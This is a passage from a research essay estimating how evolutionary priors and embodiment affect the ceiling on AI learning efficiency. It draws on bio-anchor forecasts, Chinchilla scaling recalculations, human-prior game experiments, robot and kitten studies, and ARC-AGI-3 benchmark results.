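The amount of inherited information about learning must be well below 6e9 bits, since the same genome has to build the rest of the body. Genome length limits how much information a brain can inherit, but it doesn't indicate how useful that information is. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of Cotra's report, points out that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as long as ours. The mouse genome is about as long as ours.

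A small amount of information can still save a great deal of learning. Finding one name in a list of a million by checking entries one by one takes half a million look-ups on average. Someone who has been told, in one sentence, that the list is alphabetical needs about twenty, which reduces the work by a factor of 25,000.

The small size of the genome also helps AI developers. Anything that fits into 750 megabytes would cost almost nothing to copy into every future system, if someone knew how to express it as software. The lasting cost under the offset rule would then be close to zero, though finding the software could still be expensive.

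### The search that the baseline leaves out

Cotra started from the same 1e24 FLOP as Davidson and Houlden and called it the lifetime anchor. But she did not think this would be enough to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, so she set her median 1,000 times higher, at 1e27 FLOP. The median rose to about 1e28 after she gave less weight to amounts so small that some company would probably have succeeded already.

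One of Cotra's four reasons for the factor of 1,000 was that babies may have "baked-in priors". Developers might need trial and error to work out how to give an AI the same priors, or the AI might need a fixed amount of extra learning to catch up. Cotra did not estimate how much of the 1,000 came from these priors, and she described the choice of 1,000 as somewhat arbitrary.

Astral Codex Ten emphasized this point more. It argued that humans "aren't blank slates", because the brain's structure already contains assumptions about which data to look for and how to use it. On that view, a person's training data includes everything their ancestors experienced.

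Cotra's evolution anchor estimates how much computation that would be. Animals with neurons have existed for about 6e8 years, or roughly 1e16 seconds. She assumed that 1e21 of them were alive at any moment and that each performed 1e4 FLOP per second, about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with some 7,500 synapses. Multiplying the three gives

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e41 FLOP,

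which is 17 OOMs more than one human lifetime.

This doesn't mean that AI faces an offset of 17 OOMs, because developers could probably do far better than evolution, for several reasons Cotra gave. The number of animals alive depended on how many their surroundings could feed, not on how many evolution's search for intelligence needed. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal may die of an infection. AlphaStar, an AI that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. By Cotra's figures, animal brains together perform more computation than that every second.

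Forethought's starting point makes an offset of that size even harder to defend. ASARA matches human experts at AI research after 1e28 FLOP of training, 13 OOMs below the evolution anchor. If such a system is possible, its developers have found some substitute for the inheritance without repeating evolution, and any extra training it needed is already included in the 4 OOMs between ASARA and the human baseline. The inheritance lowers the ceiling only if some of that extra training is still needed after software has improved as far as it can.

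In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that none of the advantage evolution gives human learners over AI need remain. He refers to an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and only a lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run. In this analogy, researchers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly, without training a system through the equivalent of evolution.

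Byrnes assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep neural networks, that people could understand it, and that someone eventually will, though he says he does not exactly believe these assumptions. If they hold, he expects an AI to need much less computation than the brain's 1e24 FLOP, whereas Cotra had multiplied that figure by 1,000. For example, suppose 30 neurons form a loop that only produces a steady rhythm. Simulating every neuron and connection would take a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer could replace the circuit with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Byrnes considers it plausible, by which he means a probability above 25%, that training would cost less than $10 million.

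Cotra was sceptical that researchers could soon write anything as compact as a genome. She considered a model that had one parameter for each of the genome's 7.5e8 bytes but performed as much computation as a brain. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network. Designing such a model would require either a detailed understanding of how genes build brains or an equally good invention. She calculated that if compact designs were achievable, a mouse-sized system able to pick up new video games quickly would cost only about 2 million dollars to train. In 2020 nobody had built one, despite various attempts.

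Cotra and Byrnes disagree mainly about how hard the algorithm is to find. Cotra's argument was about what people could design with the knowledge of 2020, and a software explosion would put far more research effort into the problem. If that effort succeeded, Byrnes's argument would apply and the offset would be small at the limit, though the experiments needed to get there would take computing power and time.

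Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive now looks too late, but this doesn't help much in choosing between her anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to her assumption about progress in algorithms. She assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, while later data suggested a threefold improvement each year. Using only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed her result.

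### How much people rely on what they already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much slower people become when they can't use familiar visual cues. They built a game in which the player has to collect a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an enemy. They also made altered versions with the same layout and shortest solution. For each version they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

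| Version of the game | Average minutes | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Textures that hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Hidden surfaces, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
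| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks of various colours | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all visual cues masked, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may understate how hard this version was, since the people who gave up might have taken longest.

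The players were adults, so the elevenfold slowdown does not measure what evolution contributes. They had learned that keys open doors, for example, and the computation they used to learn it is already in the 1e24 baseline. The general habits of treating distinct objects as worth investigating and expecting things that look alike to behave alike are more likely to be inherited. Dubey and colleagues concluded that these habits mattered more than specific knowledge.

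By their numbers, hiding the objects among decoys made the game 1.8 times as long as with plain blocks alone, and giving every platform and ladder a different look made it 1.6 times as long as with hidden surfaces alone. If both habits were entirely inborn and their effects multiplied, they would account for a factor of roughly 2.9, a little under 0.5 OOMs.

An earlier experiment compared people with an AI on a smaller game. Forty people finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 key presses, and another forty took 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were and what one could do with them. A learning program that rewarded itself for reaching surprising situations took about 4 million actions on each version. The people's advantage therefore fell from a factor of 1,300 to a factor of 600, or from 3.1 OOMs to 2.8, so the visual cues that the textures hid explain only a small part of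 the gap. The rest could come from knowledge that the new textures left intact, such as how gravity works, or from a better way of learning. The program dates from 2017, so the size of the gap reflects the methods of that time.

### Recalculating the gain from more data

The largest gain in Forethought's list, from giving an AI more data than a human life supplies, rests on the Chinchilla rule. The formula from the 2022 study behind that rule makes it possible to see how an inheritance would change the gain. Neither Forethought nor the researchers who fitted the formula made the calculation that follows. The formula is

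loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first number is the loss that no model can get below. The second term is the penalty for having too small a network, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

For a brain with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 data points, the size penalty is 0.007 and the data penalty is 1.240, so the loss is 1.247 above the minimum, nearly all of it due to limited data. At 6 FLOP per parameter per data point, training takes 6e23 FLOP, close to the 1e24 baseline.

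A smaller network trained on more data could reach the same loss using much less compute. The combination that needs the least compute splits the 1.247 into a size penalty of 0.563 and a data penalty of 0.684. It uses about 2.5e8 parameters, 8.4e9 data points and 1.3e19 FLOP. This reduces compute by a factor of 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs, which agrees with the 4 to 5 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden derived from the rule.

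This calculation leaves out any structure the brain inherits from evolution. Suppose that structure makes each observation as useful as ten would be without it. The brain still sees 1e9 data points and uses 6e23 FLOP, but it performs as if it had seen 1e10 data points. The data penalty falls to 0.651. An AI without the inherited structure then needs 1.7e9 parameters and 8.2e10 data points to match the brain, and its compute saving shrinks to 2.9 OOMs. If each observation is as useful as 100, the saving shrinks to 1.1 OOMs.

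| Value of the inherited structure | Gain for an AI without it (OOMs) | Gain for an AI with a free copy (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Each observation worth 10 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Each observation worth 100 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

For every factor of ten that the inheritance is worth, an AI without it loses about 1.8 OOMs. Copying the inheritance restores exactly 1 OOM, because for each factor of ten the AI then needs only a tenth as much data. The other 0.8 can't be recovered, because a brain that gets more out of each observation was never as short of data as it seemed, so correcting the shortage gains less. Under the offset rule, only the 1 OOM counts as an offset, and the 0.8 is a correction to the listed gain itself.

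An AI without the brain's inherited structure would get no advantage over the brain from a better balance of size and data if that structure made each human observation worth about 400 of the AI's, or 2.6 OOMs. The text used to train a leading model exceeds what a child hears by 5.2 OOMs, so the advantage would disappear if inherited structure accounted for half of that difference.

The absolute numbers are not believable, since nobody expects a network of 250 million parameters to match a human adult. The researchers fitted the formula to text models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and a brain has thousands of times as many. The differences between the rows are more informative, but they also depend on the formula. If the two exponents were equal, as a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters implies, each factor of ten would correspond to 2 OOMs instead of 1.8.

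All the results in the table also fall within Davidson and Houlden's range of 1 to 5 OOMs. An evolutionary inheritance is a reason to expect a value towards the lower end of that range, but subtracting it from the lower end as well would count it twice.

### Whether a prior acts like more data

The calculation assumes that inherited structure multiplies the value of every observation. A good learning rule might do that, but an inborn idea of faces probably would not. Such an idea is closer to a fixed head start, like the constant amount of catching up that Cotra described.

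At the human level, a multiplier and a head start look the same, because getting ten times the value from 1e9 observations is equivalent to starting with 9e9 extra ones. They differ in larger training runs. For a run of 1e28 FLOP, the formula gives about 6e14 data points, and 9e9 extra would be one part in 70,000. An AI without the head start could make up for it with very little extra data. A multiplier would still be worth a factor of ten in that run, so an AI without it would have a lasting offset of 1 OOM.

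The ceiling on AI software efficiency therefore depends more on which kind of inheritance humans have than on how much they know at birth. The game experiment can't show which kind they have, because familiar cues help people in each new game but much of that help comes from learning. If Byrnes is right that the essential inheritance is a learning algorithm, it is a multiplier that an AI could copy once somebody understood it.

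A prior can also do harm, which extra data from the same world normally does not. Players did worse with wrong expectations than with none, taking 6.1 minutes when the key and door looked like dangers and the real dangers looked like treats, and 4.3 minutes when everything was a plain block.

Human expectations about solid objects, gravity and other people's intentions suit the world our ancestors lived in. They may help a robot a great deal but be of little use to someone studying how a network with a trillion parameters learns. Spatial intuition often misleads people in high-dimensional mathematics. A single multiplier for all subjects is therefore too simple. Forethought's estimate depends most on the multiplier for AI research, the skill that drives a software explosion, and that multiplier could be well below the average.

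The number of data points is uncertain too. Davidson and Houlden count one per second, but a second of sight and sound carries far more information than one token of text. If a person learned as much from a second of experience as a model learns from 100 tokens, the brain would have 1e11 data points and the gain would again be 1.1 OOMs, even for a baby that inherited nothing.

### Early learning as a fixed cost

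Forethought's earlier research note at first estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, 5 to reach the human level and 8 beyond it. One reader argued in an online discussion that this was implausible, because people spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years. The reader concluded that better schooling would do little to reduce the total learning a person needs.

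The reader's evidence was that human toddlers and young chimpanzees perform similarly on many tests. If so, evolution has had millions of years to make learning in the first year or two efficient, but probably not learning at age ten, which depends on much more recent human habits. Another participant doubted the comparison because the best-known study had tested carefully selected chimpanzees against fairly average humans. This participant also thought the most valuable learning happened later, between the ages of 2 and 7 and again between 13 and 25.

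Two years out of thirty account for a fifteenth of the baseline, or about 7e22 FLOP. If nothing could reduce the compute for those two years, improvements to the other twenty-eight could reduce the total compute for a human-level education by at most a factor of 15. All seven listed gains together would then come to at most 1.2 OOMs.

But that limit applies to reaching the human level with less computation. Forethought estimates how much more an AI could learn from the same computation, and for that purpose the 7e22 FLOP is a fixed amount, only one part in 150,000 of a 1e28 FLOP run. The objection matters only if the early stage has to grow along with the rest, that is, if a far more capable mind needs a far more elaborate basic model of the world and can't build it any more efficiently than a baby does.

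One of Forethought's authors replied differently, saying that the reader had not addressed how little data the brain gets for its size. Evolution could not have removed that shortage by improving the first two years, because a longer childhood has drawbacks and an animal eventually has to reproduce. But if evolution did optimise early learning, it presumably did so partly by adding inherited structure, which the recalculation shows makes the shortage less severe, so the two quantities in dispute depend on each other.

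### The case that the brain is already efficient

A broader objection, based first on energy use, is that the whole brain is close to the best that physics allows. A brain has around 1e18 nanometres of wiring, carrying about 10 bits a second. Sending one bit reliably over one nanometre takes about 1e-19 joules, so the signals alone need about 1 watt. Synaptic operations need another 0.1 to 1 watt at the precision the brain appears to use. The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, only about ten times that minimum.

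Davidson had estimated that the brain was about 6 orders of magnitude from the limit. The two estimates differ because his counts only the theoretical minimum energy for erasing the bits in each operation, while the tighter one also includes the energy needed to move signals along wires and to make a noisy analogue component precise enough to be useful.

Neither number limits how well a brain learns, so the argument also relies on evidence about learning itself. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop early-stage detectors much like those in the brain, which suggests that both have found a good solution to the same problem.

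The argument's most relevant claim is that the brain is the right size for its experience, which leaves no imbalance for an AI to correct. The claim rests on a comparison of storage with input. Compressed as far as possible, the senses deliver about 1e6 bits a second, or 1e15 bits over 1e9 seconds. The brain's 2e14 synapses store about 5 bits each, which also gives 1e15 bits. The match is suggestive, but the Chinchilla rule is about how large a network should be to predict well with the least computation, and a network can predict well without room to store everything it has seen.

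Critics of the argument say the brain is efficient under limits that AI doesn't share. A bird flies further than an aeroplane on the same energy, but the aeroplane is faster and its fuel is cheap enough. The brain had to run on food and fit inside a skull, whereas a data centre can use a thousand times as much power for the same work if the work is valuable enough. Brain cells are also too slow for whole families of algorithms. People recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen or so steps in sequence. A computer could easily run a method that took a thousand steps but needed much less total computation, while the same method would be too slow to be useful to an animal.

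The argument that the brain is efficient excludes evolutionarily recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers, at which people are plainly inefficient. Evolution also had no chance to optimise brains for writing software or designing experiments on neural networks. The argument is strongest for vision and movement, and much weaker for the work on which a software explosion depends.

### What an AI can inherit instead

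A child starts from its genome and doesn't inherit what its parents learned, whereas an AI can start from the trained parameters of an earlier model. Byrnes expects even an unsuccessful training run to be worth keeping, since developers could probably continue from the partly trained model. If the first two years of learning can't be made more efficient, one model could go through them and all its successors could start from the result.

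This works best when the new model has the same design as the old one. Parameters from a network with a different structure usually don't fit, so the new network has to learn from the old one's outputs, which takes computation. Designs would change often during a software explosion, especially if it produced the fundamentally better learning algorithms in Forethought's list. Each new design would require this computation again, though probably as a small share of the training run, because a trained model is a much richer source to learn from than raw experience.

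Language models can also pick up many of the brain's built-in expectations from human writing, without any special design. The people who wrote the text had brains that already expected a world of objects, causes and other minds, and they described the world in those terms. A model still has to learn these expectations, whereas a baby starts with them, but the model would train on most of that text anyway.

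Developers can also create useful priors that come from neither evolution nor human knowledge. Training on abstract grid patterns, described earlier, gave a speed-up of 0.15 to 0.2 OOMs. A general head start can therefore take few resources to create, but this one is small compared with the tenfold and hundredfold inheritances in the recalculation, and nobody yet knows how much larger it could be with better patterns.

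AI researchers could improve on evolution's method. Natural selection favors changes that help an animal leave descendants, so it stops improving learning once the extra food and time required outweigh the benefit. It also works by small changes to what already exists. AI researchers can test an idea for its effect on learning alone, and can discard a design and start again. The good structure humans inherit gives them an advantage, but it is also evidence that such structure exists and fits into less than 750 megabytes, so AI researchers can try to find it too.

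## Exploring the world with a body

A body gives a child a constant stream of sights, sounds and touches. It also lets the child decide what to observe next, by turning to look, picking up a toy or dropping a spoon to see what happens. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik also separate learning by observation from learning by action in their account of autonomous learning. An AI needs a different substitute for each. Recordings can supply a sensory stream, but a recording of a block tower doesn't show what would have happened if the viewer had pulled out the bottom block.

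### Choosing what to observe

Suppose a machine has a dial that runs from 0 to 1, works below a certain setting and fails above it, and a learner wants to locate that threshold to within 0.001. If the learner only sees what happens at random settings, then after n examples the nearest one on each side of the threshold is on average about 1/n away, so the learner needs about 1,000 examples.

A learner who controls the dial can start at 0.5. If the machine works there, the threshold must be higher, so the next trial is at 0.75. Each trial halves the remaining range, and since 2^10 is 1,024, ten trials are enough. This saves 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of data, and the saving grows with precision. Finding the threshold to within a millionth takes about a million random examples or 20 chosen ones, a saving of 4.7 OOMs. (A teacher who already knew the threshold could convey it with two examples,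 one just below it and one just above.)

The saving depends on each trial ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. If the machine works everywhere except in one hidden band 0.001 wide, almost every trial rules out only a small fraction of them. Finding the band takes about 1,000 trials on average with random testing and about 500 with a systematic sweep, so choosing the trials only halves the number needed.

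Unreliable answers also reduce the gain. If one answer in ten is wrong, the learner needs at least 19 trials instead of ten, which is still a large gain. If results near the threshold are little better than chance, the learner has to repeat each trial many times and loses much more of the advantage. Choosing examples doesn't help when enough are already freely available.

A learner who chooses what to test can also miss things that a random sample would reveal. Suppose the machine fails above 0.8 and also between 0.2 and 0.3. A learner using the halving method tries 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and never tests below 0.5. About 100 of 1,000 random trials would fall between 0.2 and 0.3.

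Human exploration relies on having good guesses to test. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, describe learning as a search among possible models of an environment, with beliefs that change according to

P(Ω|e) ∝ P(e|Ω) × P(Ω).

Here Ω is a model of how the environment works and e is what the learner observes. An action helps the learner decide between rival models only if they predict different results. Setting the dial to 0.5 is the best trial because it would succeed under half of the possible thresholds and fail under the other half. Ying and colleagues cite research suggesting that children plan experiments of this kind from infancy, and inherited curiosity gives them a reason to.

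Software can choose its observations too. The halving rule takes a few lines of code, and in reinforcement learning a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. Researchers need to test whether an AI chooses observations well when nobody has told it what the dial does.

### What watching cannot reveal

Acting on the world can also supply information that further watching does not. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of students who spend little time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. Talent may explain both the short hours and the high grades, so advising struggling students to work less would be a mistake. A hidden common cause like this is called a confounder.

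In a made-up example, talented students study 2 hours a week and score 90, while the others study 6 hours and score 70. In the records, each extra hour is associated with a score 5 points lower. But an extra hour might actually raise every student's score by 2 points, which the records don't show because the less talented students study more. Records from a million more students would only make the misleading estimate more precise. A teacher who set each student's hours by tossing a coin would find the 2-point gain, because hours would no longer depend on talent.

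The mathematics of causation marks this difference with the word "do". P(grade | hours) describes the grades of students who happen to study for that many hours, and P(grade | do(hours)) describes the grades students would get if someone made them study for that many hours. Even a large dataset about the first doesn't determine the second without further assumptions.

But an AI doesn't have to perform every intervention itself. Lange and Kording note that expert knowledge, or events that happen to resemble an experiment, can also settle which causal story is plausible. Language models have read about an enormous number of experiments that people performed. A model can learn from a textbook that smoking causes cancer, just as most people do, but new questions still require intervention.

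### How much the senses deliver

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that children receive far more data than language models. In a 2024 talk he estimated that a child receives about 1.15e15 bytes through the optic nerves by the age of four (2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours). A text corpus of 1e13 tokens, at 2 bytes each, contains 2e13 bytes, so by his estimate the child has seen 57 times as much data.

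Two of his assumptions make his estimate of visual information too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of his figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so together they supply perhaps 1.2 times the information of one eye. The table shows his calculation, extended to age 12, alongside the corrected one.

| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
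|---|---|---|
| Information per fibre | 80 bits per second | 10 bits per second |
| Different information from two eyes | 2 times one eye | 1.2 times one eye |
| Whole visual stream | 1.6e8 bits per second | 1.2e7 bits per second |
| Waking seconds to age 12 | 1.7e8 | 2e8 |
| Visual total | 2.8e16 bits | 2.4e15 bits |
| Text corpus | 1e13 tokens at 16 bits | 4e13 tokens at 4 bits |
| Text total | 1.6e14 bits | 1.6e14 bits |
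| **Vision compared with text** | **about 170 times** | **about 15 times** |

The corpus in the last column is four times as large, to match the largest that developers of open models had used by 2026. But each token counts as 4 bits instead of 16, because ordinary text is predictable and so carries less information than its storage size suggests. These two changes cancel, so the drop from 170 to 15 comes entirely from the change in the figure for the eyes.

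Vision is also predictable, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. In the argument that the brain is already efficient, the estimate for the senses was about 1e6 bits per second after full compression. At that rate, a 12-year-old has received 2e14 bits, only 1.25 times the text corpus. So the child's advantage in raw data could be a factor of 15 or close to nothing, depending on how much repetition one removes.

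Even a factor of 15 would matter only if people needed the data, and Steven Byrnes's observation about blindness suggests they mostly don't. He estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. By that count, a person blind from birth gets at most a hundredth of the usual data, and a deafblind person at most a two-hundredth. In the Chinchilla formula, cutting the data 200-fold would multiply the penalty for limited data by 4.4. If the brain depended on its total sensory input in this way, losing so much data would severely impair thinking, but blind people reason and talk about as well as anyone else.

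The evidence from deafblind people is less clear than the evidence from people who are only blind, and blindness alone already removes nearly all the bits of sensory input. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Deafblindness from birth is rare, its causes often damage the brain as well, and a child with neither sense usually needs intensive teaching to acquire language.

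Blind children still have touch, language and the ability to explore. They can pick up a cup, turn it over and ask what it is for. This fits the idea that a small amount of well-chosen experience matters more than a large amount of visual experience. But children whose muscles are very weak from early life, as in spinal muscular atrophy, generally have normal intelligence even if they never walk. They can still choose where to look and what to ask, so choosing what to learn from seems to require less physical ability than one might expect.

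### Experiments on active and passive learners

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether movement matters when two animals see the same things. They raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs inside a lit cylinder with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness while the other rode in a basket on a pivoting bar that copied the first kitten's movements, so both had nearly the same view.

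After an average of about 30 hours of this, the kittens that had walked could use their eyes to guide their movements. They stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. On glass over a shallow drop and a deep one, each chose the shallow side 12 times out of 12. The eight kittens that had ridden in the basket did not reach for the table and chose between the two sides more or less at random.

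After two days of walking freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally. The tests measured visually guided movement, which these kittens had had no chance to practise. The experiment shows that some skills need feedback from one's own actions, but the amount needed was small and the result doesn't extend to abstract subjects.

*Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018) studied the visual data that toddlers produce by exploring. Bambach, Crandall and colleagues put head cameras and eye trackers on toddlers and their parents while they played together with 24 toys, then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on what each had seen. Networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys significantly better than those trained on the parents' views. Toddlers hold toys close enough to fill their view and turn them to unusual angles, so their images combined many large,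 clear views with a wide variety of rare ones.

The networks in that study benefited from the toddlers' choices without making any of their own, which suggests that an AI can get part of the value of exploration from recordings of someone else exploring.

A robot experiment makes the benefit of a body look large at first. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026), a robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited up to ten balls one after another. An "embodied" network received the camera images and the arm's joint positions, and learned to report the count and predict the next movement. Other networks received only the images. The table gives their accuracy with and without earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

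| Network | 10% of the data | 50% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied, with ImageNet training | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Embodied, without it | 90.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Images only, with ImageNet training | 60.6% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Images only, without it | 75.4% | 94.7% | 97.6% |

The best embodied network did about as well with a tenth of the data as the best image-only network did with all of it, a gain of roughly 1 OOM in data efficiency. The widest gap, 96.8% against 60.6%, exaggerates the effect because the photographs made the image-only network worse. Without the photographs, the gap is about 15 percentage points.

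The embodied network still reached 96.6% when Shangguan and colleagues scrambled the joint positions so that they no longer matched the images. They conclude that the body acts as a structural prior, a constraint that makes learning easier, rather than as a source of information. But the embodied network also processed the images in order and had to predict movements, while the image-only networks looked at a single image or averaged several. Either difference could account for some of the gain. If a network benefits as much from scrambled joint data as from real data, a developer may be able to build in the same constraint without a robot, and the lasting offset would be close to zero.

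### Practising in a simulated world

AI can make up for limited interaction by learning a simulator of its environment and practising inside it. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described in 2025, learned to play the building game Minecraft this way. It trained on 2,500 hours of video and recorded key presses from human players to learn to predict how the game would respond to an action, then improved by trial and error inside those predictions. It obtained diamonds, which takes thousands of steps in the right order, without practising in the real game. It substantially outperformed earlier methods that used 100 times as much data.

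The system learned most of what it could predict about the effects of actions when it had key presses for only 100 of its 2,500 hours of video. This suggests that a model could learn how the world usually behaves from ordinary video, and need only a small amount of interaction to learn what its own actions do.

But the people in the recordings had already done the exploring, such as digging mines and crafting tools, and Dreamer 4 used their interaction in place of its own. An agent that practises in a learned simulator also can't discover a rule that the simulator's training data gives no hint of, and it may become very good at exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

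EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns without recordings of human play. It plays a little, learns a model of the game, searches that model for good moves and repeatedly reanalyses its past play. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its scores varied widely between them, with a median of 1.29 times the human level and a mean of 2.43 times.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
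| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

It beat the human score on 15 games, but on nine of the others, people beat every deep-learning agent in the comparison. The agents did well at fast games with constant rewards and badly at games where rewards are rare, the player has to search a maze, or an action is rewarded only much later. In these harder games, an agent can play for its full two hours without learning that the goal exists, whereas a person guesses the goal from how the scene looks.

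Rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations helps it explore. With such rewards, an earlier system, Agent57, exceeded the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, though without the two-hour limit. Software can therefore explore, but doing so with little experience was harder.

All this practice takes computation. Byrnes uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later version learned the rules from only 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", he would still count all 40 million. This is correct under the offset rule, because the imagined games use chips that could otherwise train something else.

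### How ARC-AGI-3 compares exploration

The clearest recent comparison of human and AI exploration comes from the small puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, a research organisation co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop. The games take place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player uses a few keyboard keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry, and avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures such as door keys.

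Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To prevent players from winning by luck, the designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps and required that these programs never finish a level beyond the introductory one. A player has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

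The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, where a is at least h, the AI receives

(h/a)²

of the credit for that level. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. A score near zero could therefore come from a system that solved everything clumsily as well as from one that solved almost nothing. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

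*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't count how long an AI reasons or what programs it runs between moves. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience a learner needs, but not how much computation it uses to make do with little experience.

The human results come from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes anyone who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat harder to match than the average person's performance.

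When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. Models from later that spring did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose within a few months to the figures in the next table, which combines ARC Prize's *Results* with other reports.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
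|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%. The newer figure of 81.2% comes from results ARC Prize released on 4 December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

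The setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, where no leading model had got past the first. Both setups show a model the same amount of the game, so much of the remaining weakness on the standard setup comes from limited memory rather than poor exploration.

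With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once the best models understood how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games.

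GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. With the same parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% on the ordinary setup. A weakness that disappears when the software around the model changes is part of AI's current gap below the human level, so it isn't a reason to lower the estimated ceiling on software efficiency.

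This efficiency can take a lot of extra computation. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the adapted setup cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, and the electricity for their brains would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. But the cost of running AI systems is falling quickly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% with an open model on a single graphics card in nine hours. The system tried short series of moves to test its guesses about each game and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out.

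A card like that can perform very roughly 1e15 simple operations a second, similar to the usual estimate for a brain. So the system explored a whole set of new games with about as much computation as a brain uses in nine hours. This comparison leaves out both the model's training and the player's childhood, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large, lasting offset for exploration itself.

The games are much simpler than the real world. Nothing changes until the player acts, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and some games have an undo button. ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of reality. The games show that AI can choose informative experiments when each one is instant and harmless.

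### Experiments that take real time

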